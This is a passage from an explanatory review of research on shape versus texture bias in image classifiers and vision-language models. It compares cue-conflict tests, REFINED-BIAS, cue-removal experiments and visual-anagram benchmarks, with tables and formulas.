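| Qwen-VL Max | 62.4% | 85.5% | 69.7% | 68.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 59.2% | 82.6% | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 56.0% | 73.8% | 66.2% | 57.5% |
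| GPT-4V | 47.9% | 69.8% | 53.6% | 52.7% |

Among models that could do both tasks, the average shape bias was 61.6% for questions and 63.9% for captions, though the gap for individual models could be as large as ten points. Shape bias did not consistently rise with the size of the language model. In the question task, LLaVA-NeXT's shape bias fell slightly as its language model grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters.

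The captions are harder to score because many name no category. A caption such as "a colourful abstract pattern" is still assigned the closest category name. A second language model that checked GPT-4V's captions classified 60% of them as naming no category. Excluding these captions raises GPT-4V's shape bias from 53.6% to 62.9%. GPT-4V also refused to answer about 10% of the questions. Refusals are left out of the shape bias, so it is based on fewer answers.

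These figures describe models from 2023 and early 2024. The open models used encoders with different input sizes, such as 336 pixels for LLaVA v1.5 and 448 for Emu2-Chat. The makers of the commercial models disclosed few such details.

### Does the preference come from the image encoder?

A score of about 60% is far above ResNet-50's 22%, but CLIP's image encoder alone also scores about 60%. Gavrikov and colleagues therefore compared 11 vision-language models with their own encoders, testing the encoders with zero-shot classification and the full models with the question task.

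The differences ranged from 9.5 points below the encoder (Emu2-Chat) to 7.4 points above it (InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B). Only four were statistically significant, two in each direction. For most of the models, the preference for shape on this test is about what one would expect from the encoder. Gavrikov and colleagues stress that the language model changes how the system uses visual cues, and that vision-language models tend towards shape in a way that a plain encoder would not. The second claim is hard to reconcile with these results.

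The answers to individual images did change. Error consistency measures how consistently two systems succeed and fail on the same images, with 0% meaning chance-level agreement and 100% meaning perfect agreement. It ranged from 51% to 79% between the full models and their encoders. Two systems can therefore have almost the same shape bias but choose shape on partly different images.

Gavrikov and colleagues also examined the probabilities that three of the models assigned to the lettered options. The models usually gave nearly all the probability to one option. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most probable options in only 17.7% of cases. This suggests that the model has largely discarded the other cue by the time it answers, but it does not show that the cue was missing from the vision tokens.

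### How far a prompt shifts the answer

Rewording the neutral question hardly changed the shape bias of LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which stayed between 59.2% and 60.2% across five versions. Instructions that mention a cue had more effect. Gavrikov and colleagues replaced the neutral question with "Identify the primary shape in the image" or the same sentence with "texture" in place of "shape". The shape instruction often gave much the same result as the neutral question, while the texture instruction changed the answers more.

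They then used another language model to search for more effective prompts. It proposed a prompt, received the resulting shape bias and the share of answers that matched either cue, and tried again. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, some prompts lowered the shape bias to 49% and others raised it to 72%, with little change in the share of matching answers. The search used the test images, so the prompts might not work as well on new ones.

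If about 89% of the answers matched a cue under both prompts, this range means a substantial net change of roughly 250 answers out of 1,200, though most answers stayed the same. Altering the image had a much greater effect. Adding noise raised InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias to 92%, and cutting the image into small squares and shuffling them lowered it to 6%.

Instructions also have a limited effect on people. In the original experiment, the group told to report the texture still had a shape bias of about 70%.

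In a design like LLaVA's, the image encoder receives the picture but not the question, so its vision tokens are identical for every prompt. If the answer changes from "cat" to "elephant" when only the prompt's wording changes, the change must occur later, in the language model, and the tokens must have contained enough information to support either answer. A shape bias of 49% or 72% therefore describes how the whole system uses the visual representation under a particular prompt, not a fixed property of the representation itself.

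If none of the prompts tried makes a model name the texture, the encoder has not necessarily lost that information. The language model may be unable to use it, or the search may have missed a prompt that works.

### Shapes made of other things

A model that prefers shape on conflict images may still fail to recognise an object's overall form. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Hemmat and colleagues (2024) tested vision-language models on scenes whose parts form a larger shape, such as a village whose houses and trees trace the outline of an animal. People found these shapes easily, but the models struggled to recognise them.

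In a standard conflict image, a model may need only pieces of contour, such as an ear or a paw, to give the shape answer. In the village scene, the local contours belong to houses and trees, and only their arrangement indicates the animal. A vision-language model could therefore score 60% or 70% on conflict images by using local shape and still fail on these scenes. Unfamiliarity with such images could also contribute to the failures, as it did with outline drawings.

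None of the shape-bias scores above belongs to a model released in 2026. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines recent transformers with a different test, which measures whether their activations distinguish an object from its background and which cues this depends on. In several of the transformers, a readout worked as well after the textures were randomised, and the activations reflected cues that people also use, such as whether a region is convex or surrounded by another. The result held for transformers trained with labels, without labels and with captions. This is evidence that these networks encode shape, but it does not show that they favour shape over texture when naming an object.

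## Do the images and the score treat shape and texture equally?

The images and the score do not treat shape and texture equally. In the standard conflict images, texture fills the whole frame but shape only part of it, and people name the shape far more reliably than the texture. The shape-bias score also does not show how often a network recognised either cue. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) raised the shape bias of one ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 from 21.4% to 89.1% by changing only the test images.

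### Texture outside the object

Style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* argues that this favours the texture category, because a CNN adds up local evidence from across the image. In an image of a cat with elephant texture, for example, the elephant skin in the background adds to the evidence for "elephant".

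Wolff and Wolff tested this by covering everything outside the stylised object with white. In other versions, they put a landscape behind the object or shrank the object on its white background. They scored ResNet-50's labels in the usual way. They report the shape bias and the share of answers that matched either cue, and the other columns can be calculated from these two figures.

| Test images | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Answers matching neither |
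|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| Landscape background | 55.2% | 32% | 26% | 41% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| White background, half size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| White background, quarter size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% | 57% |

The white background hardly changed the share of answers that matched a cue, but among those answers a large majority for texture became a majority for shape. White also gives the object a crisp outline, so the gain could come from clearer shape, less texture, or both. The landscape version helps to separate these effects because it removes the elephant hide without making the background plain. It still raised the shape bias by 34 points, compared with 45 for white.

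Wolff and Wolff shrank the object because texture covers an area while shape lies mostly along contours. Halving an object's width halves its outline but reduces its area to a quarter. But shrinking also makes the surface pattern finer, so the higher score may partly reflect the network's failure to recognise the texture at that scale.

Tartaglini and colleagues found the same trend when they compared embeddings (late-layer activations) instead of labels. They counted a trial as a shape decision if the image with the same shape was the closer match, and otherwise as a texture decision. As they faded the background in steps, shape decisions became more common in every network. On a white background, the trained vision transformers made shape decisions in 70 to 80% of trials, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels made them in nearly all.

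An untrained ResNet-50 also made mostly shape decisions, which suggests a flaw in the measure. The two images with the same shape came from the same source picture, so their objects overlapped exactly. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore repeated the test with objects at random positions, and shape decisions still outnumbered texture decisions in every network. They found a very similar pattern when they scored the supervised networks' labels instead.

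The filled silhouettes of Geirhos and colleagues also had white backgrounds, yet CNNs favoured texture on them. Wolff and Wolff, like Tartaglini and colleagues, attribute the difference to contours inside the object, which style transfer keeps but a silhouette cut from a texture photograph loses. The result depends on how much shape an image contains, as well as how much texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that masking the background raised scores about as much as stylised training did.

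But background texture alone cannot explain the difference between people and CNNs, because people saw the same backgrounds and still chose the shape. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the networks may have trouble separating an object from its background. That would be a difference from human vision, but not a preference for an object's texture over its shape.

### Does the larger cue always win?

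Wolff and Wolff also trained networks from scratch on simple drawings to test whether the amount of a cue determines the preference. They used ten features on a black background: three shapes (a square, a triangle and a plus sign), three textures (banded, blocky and wavy) and circles in four colours. Each class combined two features, such as a plus sign and a red circle. They trained a ResNet-18 on five classes at a time, then showed it features from different classes together and counted how often it predicted each class.

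Preference for a feature rose with the number of pixels it covered, whether it was a shape, a texture or a colour. When Wolff and Wolff made the largest features small and the smallest ones large, the order of preference reversed. At a fixed size, preference for a feature fell if its colour varied from image to image, if it resembled a feature of another class, or if some training images of its class lacked it.

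They concluded that CNNs have no strong preference between shape, texture and colour once these factors are controlled. But the features in their drawings were separate objects, whereas a conflict image puts both cues on the same object. Kayyam's striped squares and dotted circles did combine the two cues, and the networks followed the texture, but there too the texture covered more of the image than the outline did.

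Counting pixels cannot make a test with photographs fair to shape and texture, because the ratio of surface to outline changes with an object's size and no particular size gives the two equal weight. The original score of 21.4% therefore measures ResNet-50 on objects of one size with one kind of background.

### How recognisable is each cue?

Geirhos and colleagues checked that their four networks recognised the source pictures, but they did not remove cue-conflict images whose shape or texture had become unrecognisable. Kim and colleagues give the example of a keyboard hidden by its elephant texture.

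In one study, 22 people labelled both the shape and the texture of conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Agreement was also higher for shape (kappa = 0.73) than for texture (kappa = 0.29). In the original laboratory experiment, people named 90% of the plain texture photographs correctly. Style transfer therefore probably made the textures much harder to recognise, although the two studies used different procedures.

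The choice of categories contributes to the problem. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier researchers chose the 16 categories to study damaged images, where large, rigid objects with clear outlines are useful. The surfaces of such objects often reveal little about their category, since a patch of painted metal could come from a car, a truck or a boat.

ImageNet-trained CNNs had the opposite imbalance. When they could use all 1,000 labels, they named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. Kim and colleagues take these low figures as further evidence that the cues are hard to recognise. This is convincing for the roughly three quarters of answers that matched neither cue, but the gap between 4% and 21% has two possible explanations. People answered two questions about each image and could get both right, whereas a network gave one top answer, so naming the texture counted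 as missing the shape. The network may have failed to recognise the shape, or it may have recognised both cues and given the texture more weight.

An image that is balanced for people can therefore be unbalanced for a network. Adjusting the images until a CNN's outputs matched the shape and the texture equally often would remove the preference that the test is meant to measure.

### What the ratio and the 16 labels hide

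Suppose one network names the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2%, and another names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape bias of 0.8:

$$\frac{8}{8+2} = \frac{80}{80+20} = 0.8$$

The two networks get the same score, although the first recognises almost nothing and the second always recognises one of the cues. The score can also rise while recognition of shape gets worse. When Wolff and Wolff shrank the objects from half to a quarter of their size, ResNet-50's shape bias rose slightly, from 87.7% to 89.1%, while the share of images it classified by shape fell from 50% to 38%.

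Restricting the network to 16 categories also inflates the counts, as with the rabbit scored as a cat. The restriction seems to affect the ratio less. Across the 14 CNNs for which Kim and colleagues list both versions, shape bias averages 17% with all labels and 19% with the restricted set. It rises from 20% to 26% for AlexNet but falls from 56% to 50% for Inception-v3.

The restricted figures are hard to reconcile. Average accuracies of 20% for shape and 30% for texture would imply a pooled shape bias of 40%, yet all but one of the 14 networks have a shape bias below 30%. Kim and colleagues may have calculated the averages differently from the individual scores.

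### Showing each cue on its own

Kim and colleagues instead propose REFINED-BIAS, a benchmark that does not use style transfer. They define texture as a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, and shape as a geometric structure that does not repeat, including the outline and distinctive parts. They collected 300 pictures for each of ten shape categories and ten texture categories, or 6,000 in all.

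To make a shape image, a program isolates the object, blurs its interior to suppress the surface pattern, and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the boundary, and rearranges them so that no larger structure remains. Kim and colleagues then checked the images by hand, although their main conclusions held without this step.

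Another 66 people named the shapes correctly 99% of the time and the textures 87% of the time, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80. ImageNet-trained CNNs, choosing from all their labels, correctly classified 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. The shape accuracy is surprisingly high for line drawings, which earlier CNNs mostly failed to recognise. Choosing categories with distinctive outlines, such as hourglass, probably helped.

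The new score uses the rank of the correct label in the network's full list of labels. If the correct label for image $i$ has rank $r_i$, the image contributes $1/r_i$, and the average over $N$ images is the network's sensitivity to that cue:

$$\text{Shape-Sens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_{\text{shape},i}}, \qquad \text{Texture-Sens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_{\text{texture},i}}$$

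The preference for shape is then

$$\text{Shape preference} = \frac{\text{Shape-Sens}}{\text{Shape-Sens}+\text{Texture-Sens}}$$

and the preference for texture is one minus this value.

Suppose a network is tested on three shape images and three texture images. If it ranks the correct shape labels first, second and fourth, its shape sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58. If it ranks the correct texture labels first, first and tenth, its texture sensitivity is (1 + 1 + 1/10) / 3 = 0.70. Its shape preference is then 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.70), or about 0.45. Accuracy alone would give one correct shape and two correct textures, a ratio of 0.33, because it counts only correct labels ranked first.

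Now suppose a weaker network ranks the shape labels second, fourth and eighth, and the texture labels second, second and twentieth. Each rank has doubled, so both sensitivities halve, to 0.29 and 0.35, but the shape preference is still 0.45, so the ratio still has the same weakness. The improvement comes from reporting the two sensitivities separately.

The table shows some of the CNN results alongside the conventional shape bias that Kim and colleagues measured on the standard conflict images. The CNNs' shape preferences follow from their sensitivities.

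| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference | Shape bias on conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| BagNet-33 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

Kim and colleagues report that ResNet-50's texture preference falls from 0.77 on the old images to 0.49 on the new ones. The sensitivities they list give 0.50, but either figure means an almost even balance between shape and texture. The new benchmark changes the images, the categories and the formula, so this comparison does not show which change contributed most to the drop.

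BagNet-9, which is limited to nine-pixel patches, had a shape sensitivity close to zero, and across the CNNs, shape sensitivity rose with the size of the receptive field. This is good evidence that recognising the shape images requires more than tiny local features, although a network could still recognise some of them from a distinctive part.

### Do the scores move in the expected direction?

Kim and colleagues base much of their case on a different kind of check. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with 31 others, each trained by one of five kinds of method, to see whether the shape preference changed as they expected. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training had no effect.

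| Training method | Networks | Expected shift | Conflict images | REFINED-BIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing or masking pictures | 8 | shape | texture (p < 0.001) | shape (p = 0.002) |
| Distorting texture | 5 | shape | shape (p = 0.003) | shape (p = 0.010) |
| Training on conflicting cues | 3 | shape | unclear (p = 0.181) | shape (p = 0.018) |
| Matching altered versions of a picture | 3 | shape | unclear (p = 0.684) | shape (p = 0.009) |
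| Adversarial training | 12 | neither | shape (p < 0.001) | unclear (p = 0.489) |

REFINED-BIAS matches the expectation in all five cases, while the conflict images match it in only one. But some of those failures are less clear than they look. The three networks trained on conflicting cues scored 23%, 31% and 37% on the standard images, all above the ordinary network's 22%. With only three networks, a rise like this can easily miss statistical significance.

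The expectations are also open to dispute. On the benchmark's project page, *REFINED-BIAS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues expect mixing and masking to encourage the use of both cues, with only a slight lean towards shape, but a small shift towards texture would be hard to rule out in advance. Kim and colleagues call adversarial training's large effect on the old score counterintuitive, because the method is meant to make networks resist tiny changes in pixels. However, a network that learns to ignore tiny changes might well also give less weight to fine texture. Researchers would have less need for a benchmark if they already knew how each method affected a network's use of shape.

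The result also depends on the categories. When Kim and colleagues substituted categories without a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four expected shifts towards shape was significant, and adversarial training did have a significant effect. They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive categories. This is reasonable if the aim is to present clear cues, but results from such a test may not apply to the many objects that people and networks recognise by a mixture of shape and texture.

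Kim and colleagues also tested larger models. They froze three OpenCLIP models, which are openly available versions of CLIP, and three DINOv2 models, which learned from 142 million images without labels, then trained a linear classifier on each model's output to predict ImageNet labels. REFINED-BIAS showed a significant preference for shape in all six. The conflict images showed one in the DINOv2 models but no clear preference across the OpenCLIP models. Kim and colleagues treat the OpenCLIP result as a failure of the old test because they expected CLIP training to favour shape. But training the classifier on ImageNet's labels may also have shifted the answers towards texture, since CLIP's shape bias on conflict images fell by almost half after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

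The separate sensitivities are most useful for quantised networks, which store their numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. Kim and colleagues reduced ResNets from 32 bits to as few as 2. As precision fell, the networks became less accurate on ImageNet, but their preference for shape on the conflict images rose. On REFINED-BIAS, their sensitivity to both cues fell, and so did their preference for shape. The networks had become worse at recognising shape on its own, so a reader who saw only the old score could wrongly conclude that lower precision improves a network's use of shape.

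### Recognising a cue and preferring it

REFINED-BIAS never puts two cues in conflict, so its score compares how well a network recognises outlines in one set of pictures with how well it recognises surfaces in another. Kim and colleagues argue that this still measures preference, and more precisely, because a failure to recognise one cue no longer counts as a preference for the other.

Their own human results suggest otherwise. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. Using these accuracies in place of the rank-based sensitivities gives people a shape preference of 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.87) = 0.53, close to neutral. But when the cues conflicted in the original experiment, 95.9% of people's counted answers matched the shape. Even if unclear textures inflated that figure, a score that puts people near one half does not measure which cue they follow.

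The adversarially trained networks show the same separation. The one with the strongest training of its type had a shape bias of 74% on the standard conflict images. On REFINED-BIAS, its shape sensitivity was 0.43 and its texture sensitivity 0.50, both lower than those of the ordinary ResNet-50. Both benchmarks' results can be true, although Kim and colleagues see them as contradictory. The network may recognise isolated outlines less well than an ordinary one and still follow shape when the two cues conflict. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* likewise describes the conflict test as a measure of which cue dominates when the two disagree.

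For a fairer test of preference, researchers could keep the texture inside the object, measure how well each network recognises each cue alone, and then combine cues that it recognises equally well. Reporting the shares of shape, texture and other answers at several object sizes would show whether a preference persists or depends on a particular way of making the images.

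## What do tests that remove or rearrange a cue show?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested which cues a network depends on, instead of which of two conflicting cues it prefers. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away much of the texture in ordinary photographs, but 28% when they cut the same photographs into 36 squares and shuffled them. They concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

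The measurements do not rule out a preference for texture, because a network can follow texture whenever the cues conflict and still recognize objects without it. They also depend on how thoroughly each cue is removed. Heinert and colleagues used a different filter and cut up the photographs differently, and they found the opposite order in a similar network.

### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 in each of 16 everyday categories, and altered each one in four ways:

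- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Neighbours of a similar colour count for more, so the filter flattens fur or brickwork but leaves strong edges fairly sharp.
- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares. Each square is about 75 pixels wide and can contain a whole head.
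- To disrupt local shape, they shuffled a 6-by-6 grid, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide. This also breaks up parts such as heads and wheels.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, so four people saw each version. The pictures appeared as briefly as in the original conflict experiment, and people clicked on one of the 16 category names or on "not clear". A network was counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above one half.

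The table shows relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered photographs divided by accuracy on the originals. For example, a network that labels 90% of the originals and 72% of the altered photographs correctly has a relative accuracy of 80%.

| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
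| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 89% | 87% | 24% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 76% | 80% | 22% | 86% |
| ViT-B/16 | 92% | 93% | 64% | 98% |
| DeiT | 93% | 94% | 73% | 97% |
| Swin | 91% | 92% | 71% | 94% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, but longer training on more heavily altered photographs raised accuracy on the 6-by-6 shuffle from 28% to 62%. The standard network's difficulty with small squares is therefore not built into its architecture. Better training did not help every CNN, since EfficientNet learned from 300 million additional images and still scored only 24%.

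CLIP came closest to people on every test except greyscale, where EfficientNet was slightly closer. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions encourages a more human-like use of cues. But DeiT and Swin, which were trained without captions, did almost as well as CLIP on the 6-by-6 shuffle.

Some networks may also have done better because shuffled pictures were more like their training images. Many modern training recipes use CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and so creates the same kind of straight seam as shuffling. Burgert and colleagues list eight of the networks as trained with CutMix and four as trained without it. The eight all kept at least 44% of their accuracy on the 6-by-6 shuffle, and the other four kept at most 42%. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between training and test images may have affected the results.

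### Preferring texture without depending on it

Suppose a network adds up evidence for each category and picks the one with the highest total. A matching texture adds 3 points and a matching shape adds 2.

| Image | Points for "cat" | Points for "elephant" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a cat | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 | cat |
| Cat with elephant skin | 2 | 3 | elephant |
| Cat with its texture removed | 2 | 0 | cat |
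| Cat with its shape removed | 3 | 0 | cat |

This network classifies every conflict image by its texture, so its shape bias is zero. It also labels every cat correctly when the texture is removed. A conflict image tests which cue contributes more, while removing a cue tests whether the remaining evidence is enough for the correct category to outscore the others. A high score on smoothed photographs therefore cannot show that a network has no texture bias. Burgert and colleagues make the same distinction when they point out that a network may prefer a cue in a conflict because that cue is more salient, but the title of their paper does not reflect it.

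The imaginary network also recognises the cat without its shape, so the example doesn't explain why shuffling did so much damage. Shuffling would have to do more than remove the 2 points for shape. The network would get the answer wrong if the cuts also reduced the texture's contribution from 3 points to 1 and the seams gave 1.5 points to some unrelated category. So unless shuffling leaves everything except shape intact, a drop in accuracy isn't evidence that a network depends on shape.

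The finding about local shape is also compatible with the texture hypothesis as Geirhos and colleagues stated it, which is that textures matter more than *global* shapes. The standard ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed and 17% when the 3-by-3 shuffle disrupted the global shape, a small difference that favours the hypothesis. The network also still differs from people, who lost about a tenth as much accuracy from smoothing.

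### How much of each cue was left?

Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue survived the alterations, on a scale where an unaltered photograph scores 1. For texture, they combined the variation in brightness within small windows with the amount of fine detail. For shape, they compared the edges before and after the alteration. The filter left 0.52 of the texture and 0.80 of the shape, whereas the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 0.18 of the shape. Because the shuffle removed much more of the shape than the filter removed of the texture, it would be surprising if the two had reduced the network's performance equally. These measurements give some support to Kayyam's objection that traces of the weakened cue explain the results, although they don't show how much of what remained was useful to the network.

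The shuffle scored 1 for texture, the highest possible score. But the measure covers only fine detail, so it misses damage to coarser patterns, and the cap at 1 hides any extra variation at the seams. A 37-pixel square can cut through a tiger's stripes as easily as through its outline. To synthesise realistic textures, Gatys and colleagues needed layers with receptive fields much wider than 37 pixels.

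To check the effect of the seams, Burgert and colleagues drew the seam lines from a shuffled picture onto the intact photograph. With a 4-by-4 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 81% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 55% after real shuffling. With an 8-by-8 grid, it kept 54% with the lines alone and 7% after shuffling. Shuffling lowered accuracy more than the lines did on both grids, but on the finer grid the lines alone caused about half the loss. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the same lines and 35% after shuffling, so the seams explain much less of its drop.

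The choice of photographs may have made texture look less important than it is. Most were the ones that a ResNet-50 had labelled most confidently, and such pictures probably contain more evidence than the network needs. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, a ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy on average when the texture was smoothed, and 24% after the 6-by-6 shuffle. Smoothing reduced accuracy more here than it did with the selected photographs, but part of that difference must come from the harder task, because a dog without visible fur may still be recognisable as a dog but not as a particular breed.

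By this measure, the network depended more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the 1,000 categories. Shuffling had unusually little effect on categories such as corn, zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls, as one would expect of objects with a repeating pattern.

The cues a network depends on also vary with what it learns to classify. ResNet-50s trained on aerial and satellite photographs lost a good deal of accuracy when the texture was smoothed. Texture is a better cue than shape in these images because a field or a residential area has a characteristic pattern but no fixed outline. ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on colour.

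### A stronger filter reverses the order

Heinert and colleagues also made separate shape and texture versions of each photograph, but with different methods. For the shape version, they used edge-enhancing diffusion, which spreads colour along edges but barely across them. After more than 16,000 small steps, the picture consists of smooth areas of colour with clear boundaries. For the texture version, they picked 32 random points and assigned every pixel to the nearest one, dividing the picture into 32 irregular polygons. They then filled each polygon with a randomly chosen piece of the same photograph.

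The table shows accuracy on the 16 categories of the original experiment, along with two measures of shape bias. The last column is the usual score on the standard conflict images.

| Network | Shape version | Texture version | Cue-decomposition shape bias | Shape bias on conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 23% | 77% | 0.304 | 0.124 |
| ResNet-101 | 33% | 85% | 0.363 | 0.181 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84% | 97% | 0.563 | 0.348 |
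| ViT-B/16 | 70% | 93% | 0.528 | 0.455 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 80% | 76% | 0.611 | 0.564 |

ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, did badly without texture and well without shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues found. The two studies used similar numbers of pieces, 32 polygons and 36 squares, but different networks, photographs and scoring rules, which could account for some of the gap. Still, the diffusion seems to remove more texture than the bilateral filter does, and polygons filled with random pieces seem to disturb a CNN less than shuffled squares do. The method of removing cues can therefore determine which cue a CNN appears to depend on more.

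Heinert and colleagues combine the two accuracies, $Q_S$ for the shape version and $Q_T$ for the texture version, into a single score. Since one version might simply be easier, they first divide each accuracy by its average over all the classifiers they tested, written $s$ and $t$:

$$S_{\text{cd}} = \frac{Q_S/s}{Q_S/s + Q_T/t}$$

The networks' average accuracy is about 0.576 on the shape version and 0.854 on the texture version. Dividing ResNet-101's accuracies by these averages gives 0.326 / 0.576 = 0.566 for shape and 0.848 / 0.854 = 0.993 for texture, so its score is 0.566 / (0.566 + 0.993) = 0.363. A score of 0.5 means that a network's balance between the cues is typical of the group, not that it uses them equally. ViT-B/16 therefore counts as slightly shape-biased even though it recognised many more of the texture versions than the shape versions.

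Across 43 classifiers, the ranking by this score closely matched the ranking on the conflict images, with a rank correlation of 0.905 (1 would mean identical order). Accuracy on the shape version alone gave a higher correlation, 0.925. Heinert and colleagues chose the polygons after comparing several methods; with shuffled squares instead, the correlation was 0.27, and with diamonds it was −0.30. The agreement therefore comes mainly from the smoothed pictures. Networks that favour shape in a conflict also tend to be able to name objects with little texture, though one doesn't guarantee the other.

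Adding the two accuracies was more useful than comparing them. Heinert and colleagues averaged each network's accuracy on the two versions and divided by its accuracy on the originals, which gives 0.59 for ResNet-101. This ratio had a rank correlation of 0.951 with robustness to noise, blur and similar damage, against 0.793 for the shape bias on conflict images. Some correlation is expected, because the ratio and robustness both measure how well a network performs on altered photographs. But the result suggests that being able to use either cue helps more than preferring shape. The pattern did not hold for the study's 23 other networks, which label every pixel of a scene and whose robustness depended more on their performance on the smoothed pictures.

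### Sixteen pieces, two animals

The 3-by-3 shuffle is a weak test of global shape. Even people lost only 3% of their accuracy, probably because one large square often contains enough of an object to identify it. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, argue that conflict images have a similar weakness. They found that networks trained on stylised images learn to ignore the style, but that their shape bias comes mainly from local detail. They built the Disrupted Structure Testbench to directly measure sensitivity to an object's overall structure, meaning the arrangement of its local components.

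A stricter test uses pieces that are no help on their own. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) made pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. In one order the pieces form a wolf, for instance, and in another an elephant. A diffusion model generates both at once:

1. The program starts with a canvas of random noise, and the model predicts what noise to remove to bring it closer to a painting of a wolf.
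2. The program rearranges the 16 squares of the canvas into the second order, and the model makes another prediction, this time for an elephant.
3. The program puts the squares of the second prediction back in the first order, adds the two predictions together and removes some noise accordingly.
4. It repeats these steps until a finished picture remains.

The set has 72 pairs, drawn from nine animals. The prompts all ask for "simple black paint texture on a grey background", so the surface gives little away. Doshi and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the network names both animals. The configural shape score is the fraction of correct pairs:

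$$\text{CSS} = \frac{\text{pairs with both animals named correctly}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A network that recorded only which pieces were present would give both pictures the same label. It could get one picture in every pair right, for an accuracy of 50%, but its configural shape score would be zero. Random guessing among nine animals would get both pictures right in about 1.2% of pairs (1/9 × 1/9).

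| Network | Pairs correct, out of 72 | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 1 | 1% |
| BagNet-33 | 4 | 6% |
| ResNet-50 | 12 | 17% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 17 | 24% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14) | 44 | 61% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | 56 | 78% |
| EVA-CLIP (ViT-G/14) | 56 | 78% |

SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, like CLIP, learned from images paired with text. The best of the 86 networks scored close to people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. When Doshi and colleagues repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, the new scores correlated almost perfectly with the original ones (r = 0.99).

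SigLIP and the transformer trained with labels both use a ViT-B/16 and have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, 75% and 76%. But SigLIP recognised more than three times as many pairs, so attention alone does not make a network sensitive to arrangement. Doshi and colleagues attribute the difference to training that makes a network relate parts of a picture to the whole. DINOv2, for example, learns to produce the same output from a small crop as a second network produces from a larger view. But the successful networks also learned from many more images, and the comparison can't show how much each factor contributed.

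How a transformer represents position also seems to matter. The ViT-B/16 in the table, which adds a learned code for each patch's place in the grid, recognised 17 pairs. Versions that instead encode the patches' positions relative to one another recognised between 28 and 38.

### A high shape bias without a sense of arrangement

Training on stylised images, adversarial training, and keeping only the strongest activations all raise shape bias on conflict images, but they did little or nothing to raise the configural shape score. Across all 86 networks, the two scores had a correlation of 0.64, so one accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. These results support Wen and colleagues' view that a network can choose the shape in a conflict image based on local pieces.

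Doshi and colleagues found further signs of this in the conflict images themselves. They mapped which parts of a picture most influenced a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, and these were often small fragments rather than the whole object.

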